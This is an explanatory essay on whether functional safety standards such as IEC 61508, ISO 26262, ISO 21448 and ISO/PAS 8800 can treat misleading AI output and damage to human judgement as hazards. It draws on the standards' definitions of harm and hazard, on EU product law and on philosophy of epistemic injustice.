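# Can functional safety standards cover misleading AI outputs and harm to human judgement?

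## What functional safety is, and why misleading AI output is a hard case for it

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. These systems include sensors that detect a hand in the wrong place and valves that shut when pressure rises. Engineers developed functional safety for equipment that can crush, burn or poison people. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, first published the main international standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. Industries from railways to chemical plants have since based their own standards on it.

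Some AI systems fit this picture fairly easily because they steer a car or control a valve, so a wrong output has a direct physical effect. Others only produce text or numbers for a person to read. A wrong answer can still lead to an injury if the reader believes it and acts on it, but it is far from obvious that standards written for protective equipment cover this case.

A protection counts as functional safety only if something has to operate at the right moment. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A heat sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it protects against the same hazard.

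### A press with a light curtain

A power press that stamps sheet metal drives a heavy slide down onto a die, and the operator reaches in between strokes. A light curtain, a row of light beams with detectors opposite, spans the opening. *Presence Sensing Devices*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes how the press operates with the curtain. The operator puts the workpiece in and starts the stroke with a foot switch or a two-hand control. If anything interrupts the light while the slide is moving down, the slide stops. While the slide is moving up, the controls may ignore the curtain so that the operator can take the finished part out.

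In IEC 61508 terms, the press is the equipment under control, and the hazardous event is the slide closing on a hand. The safety function is to stop the slide whenever something breaks the light field during the downstroke, and the safe state is a stationary slide. The light curtain, the logic that reads its signal, and the clutch and brake that stop the slide together make up the safety-related system. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the same chain on a pressure vessel, in which sensors measure the pressure, a programmable controller processes the readings, and a valve shuts.

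The safety requirements for the press are concrete. The curtain must be far enough from the die that the slide stops before a hand arrives. Under the US press regulation, this distance is the stopping time multiplied by an assumed hand speed of 63 inches per second, so a press that takes a fifth of a second to stop must have its curtain more than 12.6 inches away. If the curtain fails, under the rules that OSHA lists, the normal stopping action must still work, the press must not start another stroke until someone has repaired the fault, and the system must indicate the failure.

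The idea of a safe state is less simple than the example of the press suggests. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, a critical chapter on the standard, gives the airbag as an example. An airbag protects the people in a crashing car, but the car is wrecked all the same, so nothing has returned to a safe state. By the letter of the definition, the airbag therefore performs no safety function. Ladkin proposes treating it as an "honorary" safety function because it makes the injury less severe.

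### From hazard analysis to verification

Before anyone designs a protective system, engineers describe the equipment and its surroundings. They then list the ways it could go dangerously wrong, both in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an operator reaching around the edge of the curtain to save time. This step is the hazard analysis. Together with the rating of each hazard, it makes up the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

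Engineers then choose a remedy for each hazard, in a fixed order of preference. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international report on functional safety and AI called ISO/IEC TR 5469, puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Functional safety belongs to the second step. This order treats information as a protection, but when AI output is misleading, the information is the source of the danger.

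The chosen remedy becomes a written requirement that states what the safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do. The risk assessment determines how reliable it must be, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people come near the danger. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, at safety integrity level 2. The equivalent requirement for the press would specify the light field, the stopping time and a safety integrity level.

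Engineers then allocate the requirement to particular parts and build them. Verification checks at each stage that the result meets what the previous stage specified. At the end, validation tests the installed system against the original safety requirements. On the press, that means breaking the beams at different heights, timing the slide, and deliberately introducing a fault in the curtain to see whether the next stroke stays blocked. Further duties cover maintaining, modifying and eventually scrapping the machine.

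The standard's diagram shows this process as a straight line, with a single box for hazard analysis near the start. Ladkin objects that real projects do not work this way, because new hazards keep turning up during design and coding. In his example of a level crossing, nobody can ask what happens when the cable between the train sensor and the processor breaks until somebody has decided to use a cable. The text of the standard does allow for repeated analyses, but Ladkin thinks they are inevitable. His point is particularly relevant to AI because much of what a trained model does is discovered only after training.

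### Integrity levels

The "level 2" in the blade requirement is one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that has to act no more than about once a year, which engineers call low demand, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function will fail when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
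| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A light curtain may have to act every day, so it is rated on a different scale, the rate of dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 2, that rate is between one failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours.

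These numbers suit parts that wear out at random. They don't suit design and software faults, which recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that nobody can in general put a probability on such systematic failures. A developer who meets all the standard's requirements may still claim the target for a safety function. A SIL therefore rests partly on measurement and partly on evidence of careful work. A language model's wrong sentences don't come from worn parts, so any claim about the model's reliability would have to rely heavily on evidence of careful work.

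Car makers use a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers derive it from three ratings of a hazardous event: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how well the driver or others could keep control. Unintended swerving at motorway speed would typically rate D. A grade below A, called QM for quality management, requires only ordinary good practice. The ASIL mainly sets how strict development and testing must be, and no official table converts it into a SIL.

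### The four standards

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard. It applies in any industry and is the base for more specific standards. It covers safety functions performed by electrical, electronic or programmable systems, from relays to software. The current edition is IEC (2010). Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC's 2026 entry still lists it as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the likely date.

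ISO 26262 applies the same approach to road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, on the assumption that their intended function is safe when they work as designed.

ISO 21448, by contrast, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning safety from hazards that arise although nothing has broken. For example, a working camera and correct software can fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. The standard applies to driver assistance and automated driving at every level of automation, and ISO (2022) describes it as a complement to ISO 26262.

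ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the risk that errors or shortcomings in an AI component cause a road vehicle to behave dangerously. It extends the two older vehicle standards to machine learning.

### What the document types are worth

The letters in these titles show how much agreement there is behind a text. An international standard has gone through national votes and contains requirements that a product can meet or fail. Following one is voluntary in itself, though it can carry legal weight. According to Ladkin, the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, which English law requires.

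A technical report (TR) contains information but no requirements. CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2019), the European edition of an IEC introduction to the subject, is a TR. IEC committees may publish a TR when they have gathered material that differs from what a standard contains, such as an account of the state of the art. A technical specification (TS) contains requirements, but covers a subject where the technology is still developing or full agreement is some way off. A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent need and requires less consensus, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years. ISO 21448 began as a PAS in 2019 and became a standard three years later.

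The prefix prEN marks a draft European standard, which national bodies can still change or vote down. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 circulated in Europe as a prEN, with a notice on the cover that it "should not be used for reference purposes". Once a European standard is finished, the European Commission can list it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, and manufacturers can then use it to show that they comply with the corresponding law. Technical reports and specifications rank below standards, but they may matter more in practice than their status suggests, since Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to ask for them as well.

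### Two meanings of risk

Functional safety defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives both definitions and accepts them as valid for AI, but uses the first.

Something can be a risk in the ISO 31000 sense without being one in the functional safety sense. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the airline faces a lawsuit and bad publicity, but nobody is in physical danger. ISO 31000 also counts positive effects on objectives as risk, so a manager can reasonably weigh a likely gain against a possible loss. The functional safety definition does not include gains. When a company's risk register rates "misinformation" as high, a safety engineer cannot tell whether someone might get hurt or the share price might fall. Misreading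 a low rating is worse, because it may mean only that the company would hardly suffer, whatever happened to the person who believed the answer. From here on, "risk" means the probability and severity of harm unless the text names the other sense.

Even the narrower meaning is unclear when one activity can cause several harms. Ladkin observes that a regular cyclist is certain to get scratched sooner or later and has a small chance of being killed, and asks which severity should go with which probability. Engineers avoid this problem by rating each hazardous event separately, which works for a press because the list of events is short. A program that answers any question has no such list, and it can make many trivial errors as well as a few that could kill someone.

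### When the output is a sentence

A cleaner might ask a chatbot whether two products are safe to mix, get a confident yes, and be breathing chlorine gas a minute later. The injury is physical, but the other terms of functional safety fit badly. The equipment under control would have to be the bucket that holds the mixture, and the software causes no machine movement that could be stopped. There is also no obvious safe state. Silence would have protected this cleaner, but it would fail someone who asks how to rinse the same chemical out of their eyes. The same difficulty arises when a hospital program scores a patient's risk too low and a nurse, relying on the score, goes to another patient instead.

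The standard's history gives some support for including such cases. The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include a crane's safe load indicator and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". The IEC also counts a human operator's critical actions as part of the system. This is decent evidence of what the IEC had in mind twenty years ago, but it shows less about the present rules. The list comes from an introductory guide, and CENELEC tells readers to use the later version of that guide only with the first edition of IEC 61508. The IEC's draft third edition still accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but states that it does not cover the related human factors in detail. Unlike the chatbot, a crane indicator also serves one known machine and addresses one known danger.

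People who rely on such systems for years may also get worse at telling what is true, even if nobody is injured.

When misleading AI output does lead to injury, the output is a sentence or a score, and a person does the dangerous act. Can a standard written for machines treat that output as a hazard, and could anyone design a safety function to guard against it?

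## How the standards define harm and hazard

Misleading output counts as a hazard in these standards only if it fits their definitions, where a few words make a large difference. Most of the wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that draft safety standards. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), covers services and systems as well as products. Committees should apply it to every new standard, and to existing ones at their next revision.

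Guide 51 defines both hazard and risk in terms of harm. If an outcome does not count as harm, nothing that leads to it counts as a hazard, and it carries no risk as the guide defines it, however often it happens.

The table below gives the wording of each definition. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the IEC 61508 definitions in its edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469. The ISO 26262 definitions appear in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) and in a Korean glossary, *ISO 26262 용어*.

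| Document | Harm | Hazard | Hazardous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014 | "injury or damage to the health of people"; also damage to property or the environment (3.1) | "potential source of harm" (3.2) | "event that can cause harm" (3.3) |
| IEC 61508-4:2010 | "physical injury or damage to the health of people"; also damage to property or the environment (3.1.1) | "potential source of harm" (3.1.2) | "event that may result in harm" (3.1.4) |
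| ISO 26262-1:2018 | "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" (3.74) | "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item" (3.75) | "combination of a hazard and an operational situation" (3.77) |
| ISO 21448:2022 | No entry; ISO 26262-1 applies | "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" (3.11) | No entry; ISO 26262-1 applies |
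| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Hazards come from analysis under those two standards | As for hazard |

The definition of harm determines which outcomes a standard covers. In IEC 61508, harm can be injury to people or damage to property or the environment. ISO 26262 covers only harm to people. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this leaves out losses such as property damage, so a driverless lorry that destroys an empty bus shelter has done no harm under ISO 26262. A note in Guide 51 extends its scope to long-term health consequences, so the damage need not be sudden. But none of the definitions mentions lost income, a ruined reputation or a mistaken opinion.

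Defining a hazard as a "potential source of harm" puts no limit on how the harm comes about. The definition covers both a suspended load and a wrong instruction to the person standing under it. IEC 61508 narrows its scope through its safety functions, which must bring some equipment to a safe state or keep it there. A hazard that involves no such equipment can therefore meet the definition but fall outside what the standard's safety functions address.

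Guide 51 also treats poor information as something that makes injury more likely, although the guide does not call it a hazard. It counts people as vulnerable consumers, at greater risk than others, if they cannot get safety information or cannot read well.

### A cause inside the definition of hazard

The two older vehicle standards add a cause to the definition of hazard. In ISO 26262, a hazard must arise from malfunctioning behaviour of the item, meaning the vehicle system under analysis. A note restricts this definition to the ISO 26262 series and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general one.

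That wording did not fit ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Below the new definition, ISO records that it replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level", and removed the note about the more general definition.

The new wording is somewhat circular. A hazard is now a source of harm that comes from hazardous behaviour, and ISO 21448 has no entry for "hazardous behaviour". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* infers from the standard's diagrams that the term means behaviour that may lead to a hazard and results from a functional insufficiency under some triggering condition. Elsewhere, ISO 21448 allows developers to use physical parameters to decide when behaviour is hazardous, and its example of emergency braking for a misread road sign specifies how hard the car brakes and for how long.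 Such parameters are much harder to find for a sentence on a screen than for braking.

"Hazardous event" has a similar gap. ISO 21448 uses the phrase, but the cross-reference leads to the entry for "event", which is defined as an occurrence at a point in time. Its diagrams instead pair a hazard with a scenario whose conditions allow it to cause harm, which is close to how ISO 26262 defines "hazardous event".

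For misleading output, the cause a standard requires for a hazard matters more than its definition of harm. Suppose a car's navigation screen shows an open road where a bridge has collapsed, and the driver trusts it and drowns. A death is harm under every definition in the table. But the software displayed its outdated map exactly as designed, so there was no malfunction and therefore no hazard to analyse under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also covers hazards without a malfunction, but they must come from hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, and this car went where its driver steered it. One could argue that what a car displays is part of how it behaves, and under ISO 21448 a driver's confusion about which mode the car is in can lead directly to a hazard.

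Widening the definition of harm in ISO 26262 would not bring in the bridge case. Even if every false belief counted as harm, the screen would still not meet the definition of a hazard, because nothing malfunctioned. Dropping the malfunction requirement would bring the case in without any change to the definition of harm. When misleading output leads to an ordinary injury, the definition of harm already covers that injury, so whether the case is included depends on the cause.

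The added cause divides the work between standards and does not reflect a judgement about what is dangerous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) leaves out fire, smoke, radiation and electric shock unless a malfunction directly causes them. ISO 21448 leaves out eye damage from the laser beam of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, and refers readers to the laser safety standard, IEC 60825. An exclusion does little damage when another standard covers the hazard, but none of the documents in the table offers a comparable standard for a false sentence from a working system.

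*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) presents the same division as a causal chain. Electrical failures and functional insufficiencies are separate sources of hazardous behaviour, which leads to harm. Covering misleading output would require either stretching "behaviour" to include telling someone something or adding another route to harm.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 takes over and adds

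ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), excludes hazard analysis from its scope and leaves it to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under more specific standards. Its scope and introduction do not change the meaning of harm or hazard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, so both of the added causes still apply. For AI terms it uses ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary, except where that vocabulary conflicts with safety terms.

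The additions concern AI models, data and errors. An AI system is an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models" (3.1.17). An AI model generates "an inference or prediction" from its input, and human knowledge does not completely define how it does so (3.1.7). Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, find this narrower definition more useful than those in the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989, which they consider broad enough to include any sufficiently complex rule-based program. The broad definitions have an advantage here, though, because they list content and recommendations among the outputs of AI, and people read and believe those outputs. The narrower definition ties the AI system to a component of a vehicle.

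*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), from the British standards body BSI, describes the development of software that recognises stop signs. Engineers first analyse the whole vehicle. They treat a missed sign as a safety matter because it can lead to the car failing to stop, and they set how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. They then use that limit, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking performance to derive requirements for the software. It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

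The software's detections go into a database of surrounding objects, which Hawkins describes as the "current belief about the state of the world". In that sense, ISO/PAS 8800 already deals with false beliefs, but it covers only errors in the car's database, not mistaken beliefs held by the driver.

These vocabularies may change. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for the first part of a new ISO 8800 series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. This part will define the terms for all the others. Its scope is still undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level due to AI errors", so the new series seems unlikely to drop the cause from its definitions. ISO has also listed the ISO 26262 vocabulary for revision since July 2024.

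### A poisoning and a false alarm

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a feverish child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, and the child suffers liver damage. This is harm under all five documents. There would also be a hazard under Guide 51 and IEC 61508, though analysts might disagree about what it is. One might say the hazard is the drug's toxicity and the wrong answer merely exposed the child to it, while another might call the answer itself a potential source of harm. The poisoning counts as harm either way, but the choice affects which remedies people look for. An analyst who lists only the drug as a hazard will think of smaller bottles and better labels, and may never examine the chatbot.

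The vehicle standards don't cover the same case, even if the parent asked the car's own voice assistant. The injury counts as harm, but the car did nothing that the standards define as hazardous.

A false alarm fits these definitions more easily. If a false fire alarm goes off in a crowded theatre and someone breaks a hip on the stairs, the broken hip is the harm and the panic only led to it. If everyone had walked out frightened but unhurt, there would have been no harm, at least if harm means physical injury. Safety engineers know this problem well because alarms are themselves protective devices. ISO/IEC requires care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

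The vehicle standards also come closest to covering false alarms. Hawkins treats the detection of a stop sign that isn't there as a safety concern, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. In that example the car itself brakes, but suppose a failed sensor makes the dashboard warn of brake failure, and the alarmed driver swerves into a wall. The warning is a malfunction of the item, so there is a good case for calling it a hazard under ISO 26262, even though the driver swerved. If instead the sensor worked and the software misjudged a harmless reading, the driver would see the same warning and have the same crash, but the relevant standard would be ISO 21448, and coverage would depend on whether a warning light counts as behaviour at the vehicle level.

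### Whether health includes mental health

In a third case, a chatbot spends months advising a lonely user to stop seeing friends, and a doctor eventually diagnoses a depressive illness. The user has no bodily injury, so whether there is harm depends on what "physical" describes in "physical injury or damage to the health of people". If it describes only "injury", damage to health is a separate kind of harm and can include depression. If it also describes "damage", only damage to the body counts.

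The history of the phrase favours the first reading. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, from 1990, defined harm as "Physical injury and/or damage to health or property". The "and/or" suggests that "physical injury" is separate from "damage to health or property". It would also be odd to specify "physical" for property damage, which is almost always physical.

The 2014 edition then dropped "physical". Its foreword lists the main changes, including a switch from "harmful event" to "hazardous event", but does not specifically mention this one. Perhaps the drafters considered it a minor tidying change, although the listed update of consumer safety terms might cover it. The same edition counts a person's "physical or mental condition" among the things that can make a consumer vulnerable. The drafters evidently recognised that a person's mental condition could be a reason they get hurt, and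 they left "health" unqualified when they defined harm.

There is also evidence for the narrower reading. The medical device standard ISO 14971 dropped the word "physical" from its definition of harm in 2019. The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) called the change subtle but very important, writing that harm was "no longer limited". If removing "physical" widened the definition, the old wording must have been narrower. IEC 61508-4, ISO 26262-1 and the entry for *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, still use that wording. A second Electropedia entry, from a guide to risk assessment, doesn't mention health. It covers "physical injury or damage to persons, property, and livestock", which is very hard to read as including depression.

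A diagnosed depressive illness is therefore fairly clearly harm under Guide 51 as it now stands. It is probably also harm under the best reading of the definition in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, but engineers do not usually read the definition that way. Nolte and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as one of many technical standards that interpret risk in terms of physical harm. ISO 26262's severity ratings run from light to fatal injuries, so an engineer who wanted to rate depression would have to add a category. The question is partly academic for the vehicle standards, because the lonely user's chatbot involves no vehicle behaviour.

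### Psychological injury in EU product law

EU law covers mental health more directly. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe for people's health. Its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and gives depression and loss of sleep as examples of risks that new technologies might bring. The preamble creates no duties of its own, but it guides interpretation, so it is hard to argue that "health" in the regulation means only physical health.

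The main text of the new Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation when a defective product injures them, and it counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. The user with diagnosed depression would meet that condition, but someone who was only upset would not. A car maker could therefore follow ISO 26262 without ever rating a psychological injury and still owe compensation for one. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which covers death and personal injury but does not mention psychological health.

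The directive also expressly counts software as a product, but whether it covers chatbot output is unclear, because the preamble adds that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium.

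A chatbot's answer resembles the horseradish column in that it is information a reader chose to follow. But a newspaper can be sound despite one bad column, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so a program that produces dangerous ones seems defective in a way that paper and ink are not. Courts will have to decide whether this difference outweighs the similarity. EU law recognises more kinds of injury than the standards do, but it has much the same difficulty with how the injury comes about.

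### A false belief and nothing more

Finally, suppose someone asks a chatbot when two medieval kings signed a treaty, gets the wrong year and believes it for life. No definition in the table covers this, even if a million people believe the same wrong year. There is no injury, illness or damage, so there is no harm, and without harm the answer cannot be a hazard.

A false belief that has not yet hurt anyone can still be a hazard, because a hazard is a *potential* source of harm. If a chatbot wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible and the user happens to throw it away, nobody is harmed, but the answer was as dangerous as if the user had eaten the mushroom. The definitions exclude beliefs that could not lead to injury or damage, and an analyst has to decide which beliefs those are before knowing what anyone will do with them. This is easy in the treaty example but harder for a wrong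 claim about, say, how a vaccine works, which might never affect a decision or might influence one years later.

Some safety researchers would broaden the definition of harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* extends it to violations of stakeholder values, the things that people affected by a system care about. Nolte and colleagues give the example of an automated car that deals badly with emergency responders, which may be a serious failure even if nobody gets hurt. A false belief could then count as harm if being correctly informed is one of those values. None of the five documents contains this proposal, although a European draft for the AI Act also defines harm more broadly.

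## What informational and epistemic hazards are

A wrong painkiller dose and a wrong treaty date both leave someone with a false belief, but the wrong dose could also poison a child. Two terms help distinguish such cases. An informational hazard is a potential source of harm that takes effect when someone believes or acts on an output. An epistemic hazard is a potential source of damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs, whether or not other harm follows.

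The term "informational hazard" describes a way of causing harm without changing what counts as harm. "Epistemic hazard" adds a new kind of harm, such as a population losing the ability to tell good advice from bad. Anyone who wants a standard to cover that loss therefore has to argue about what counts as harm.

A chatbot can be both an informational and an epistemic hazard. If it gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, it is an informational hazard. If the parent has stopped reading labels after years of asking the chatbot, it is also an epistemic hazard, even if every dose it gave was right. Epistemic damage does not require a false output. A calculator that never makes a mistake can still leave its owner unable to do long division, although few people would mind losing that skill.

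### How an output misleads

A misleading output gives its user a false belief, and it can do so in at least five ways.

| How it misleads | Example | What a fact check would find |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A chatbot tells a climber that a thin accessory cord will hold a falling adult | The sentence is wrong |
| Omission | A medicines app gives the right dose of a painkiller but leaves out that common cold remedies contain the same drug | Every sentence is true |
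| False confidence | A program labels a mole "benign" and gives no sign that it was a close call | The label may be right, but the certainty has no basis |
| Stale data | A hospital screen shows a blood pressure from forty minutes ago as the current one | The reading was true when the nurse took it |
| Misleading display | A ward list is in alphabetical order, and a nurse reads it as an order of urgency | Every entry is correct |

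Only the false statement is sure to fail a fact check, so some familiar terms are of limited use. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) uses "misinformation" for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, and "disinformation" for the part of it that is deliberately false. A hallucination is plausible but inaccurate output from an AI tool, which has no intent to deceive. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. None of these terms fits the medicines app, because nothing in its answer contradicts the evidence, even though its user could still take a double dose.

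Something can be a hazard whether or not anyone intended it, but intent can affect the remedy. Shao argues that fact-checking and similar measures are often based on the assumption of a human communicator with motives, so they may work less well on unintended errors.

Whether an output misleads also depends on who reads it. A nurse who has worked on the ward for years knows that the list is alphabetical, but a temporary nurse may not. Users can also contribute to the error by writing vague or conflicting prompts, which make hallucinations more likely. A light curtain is simpler because it stops the press regardless of whose hand is in the way.

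In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the related term "careless speech" for plausible, confident and inaccurate output from language models. They describe its harm as cumulative and long-term, which makes it closer to an epistemic hazard than to a single error such as a wrong dose.

*Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on AI safety, is about changes to other people's knowledge or beliefs that a system's objective doesn't specify. If someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, the person who was looking forward to it now has a false belief that it is still there, even though nobody told them anything. Similarly, if a robot moved a ward's emergency drugs to a tidier shelf, the nurses would be wrong about where the drugs were. The robot would have produced no misleading output, unless its failure to report the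 move counts as one.

### When true information does the damage

"Informational hazard" is easy to confuse with the older term "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines the older term as a risk from spreading *true* information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He expressly sets aside false information and remarks that many of the ways it causes harm are obvious, such as misleading people into believing that a carcinogenic drug is safe.

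The two problems need nearly opposite remedies. The pathogen sequence is less dangerous if fewer people see it, but the parent with the wrong dose needs more or better information. A developer who made the chatbot say less in response to every danger would reduce the first problem but could easily make the second worse.

There is some overlap, however. Strictly, correct instructions for making a poison also meet the definition of an informational hazard, because someone has to act on them. Functional safety standards struggle mostly with outputs that mislead the people who use them, and true information can do that too. Bostrom describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel tended to give higher estimates. The number was accurate but irrelevant, and it made their estimates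 worse.

In another of Bostrom's examples, Bob believes that every word of a certain scripture is true. He learns that it commands people to drink sea water, and he could harm himself by obeying. What he learned is true, and it is dangerous to him only because of a false belief he already had. An accuracy test of outputs would not flag the wheel or what Bob learned.

### Three cases

These hazards can do damage in more than one way, so the cases are numbered. In case 1, a misleading output leads to physical harm, which here means injury to people or physical damage to property or the environment. The poisoned child and the cleaner who breathed in chlorine are both examples.

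In case 2, a misleading output leads to financial loss, unfair treatment or another non-physical harm. For example, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline faced legal consequences. A depressive illness without bodily injury also belongs in case 2, although it is fairly clearly harm under ISO/IEC Guide 51. The boundary between cases 1 and 2 therefore closely but not exactly matches the limit of what the standards count as harm.

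In case 3, the damage is to people's judgement itself. They may lose a skill or trust the wrong source, or a whole population may come to make the same errors.

People who habitually rely on a tool can lose the skill to do the task without it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, extend this idea from tasks to beliefs. They define "belief offloading" by three conditions: the person adopts a belief because of the system's output, acts or reasons on it, and continues to do so later and in other settings. The third condition separates belief offloading from one-off reliance, such as following a single bad direction from a navigation app. However, the paper presents all three conditions as necessary and later allows that the first two may be enough.

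Belief offloading does not always harm judgement, either. Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who shops at an upmarket supermarket because a chatbot suggested it and gradually comes to identify with its customers. This person has changed, but their judgement isn't obviously worse.

Misplaced trust can arise even when a system is usually right. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), users may assume the system has already considered their reasons, and so set those reasons aside more completely than they would for a human expert. A patient who reacts badly to a drug would probably mention it to a doctor, but might assume a program already had this on record. This can leave people worse off than if they had deferred to a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to detect.

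*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for a related condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. The user has an answer without having judged it, which can happen even when the answer is correct.

When many people ask the same few systems, they can end up with the same errors. Guingrich and colleagues note that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. *Position* (2026) notes that search engines showed competing sources and left users to compare them, whereas a chatbot combines the sources into one answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that critical review by people may become obsolete if AI agents come to dominate the production of knowledge, and errors would then be harder to catch.

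These are mostly arguments about what could happen, rather than measurements of how often people rely on wrong outputs. Shared errors were also common before chatbots, for example in a country with only two television channels. Unlike television, a chatbot also answers people's private questions, such as those about a rash or a tenancy.

### Whether being misled is a wrong in itself

Most people would agree that case 3 is bad if it eventually gets someone hurt. Some philosophers also think that damage to a person as a knower matters even if it leads to no other harm. In the best-known version of this view, Fricker (2007) argues in *Epistemic Injustice* that someone can be wronged specifically in their capacity as a knower, and that this capacity is essential to human value.

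*Carving at the Joints* (Dunne and Kotsonis, 2024) summarises the two forms of injustice that Fricker describes. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker too little credibility, as when a police officer disbelieves a witness because she is black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts a person needs to make sense of an experience. Carmita Wood, for example, left Cornell University in the 1970s after sexual harassment that she had no adequate way to describe, and the university denied her compensation.

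On Fricker's account, the primary harm is being degraded as a knower, and the lost compensation is secondary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes the primary harm as intrinsic, so the witness has suffered it even if another officer believes her an hour later and the case goes well.

A user misled by a chatbot is in a somewhat different position from the witness whose knowledge is ignored, because the user lacks knowledge and trusts the chatbot too readily. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) connect the two in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, arguing that when an algorithm is involved, the injustice requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility. Their main examples are models that repeat prejudices from their training data, people who use models to fabricate offensive content, models that misrepresent marginalised groups, and unequal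 access to information.

They also cite earlier work on programs that score a patient's risk of opioid misuse. If a doctor trusts a mistaken score over the patient's own account of her pain, the score has both misled the doctor and discredited the patient, who may go without treatment.

More recent work on AI emphasises epistemic agency, which *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) uses to mean the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. AI can weaken that control through deliberate manipulation, through "epistemic bubbles" that leave out other voices, and by making statistical correlations more readily available than knowledge of causes.

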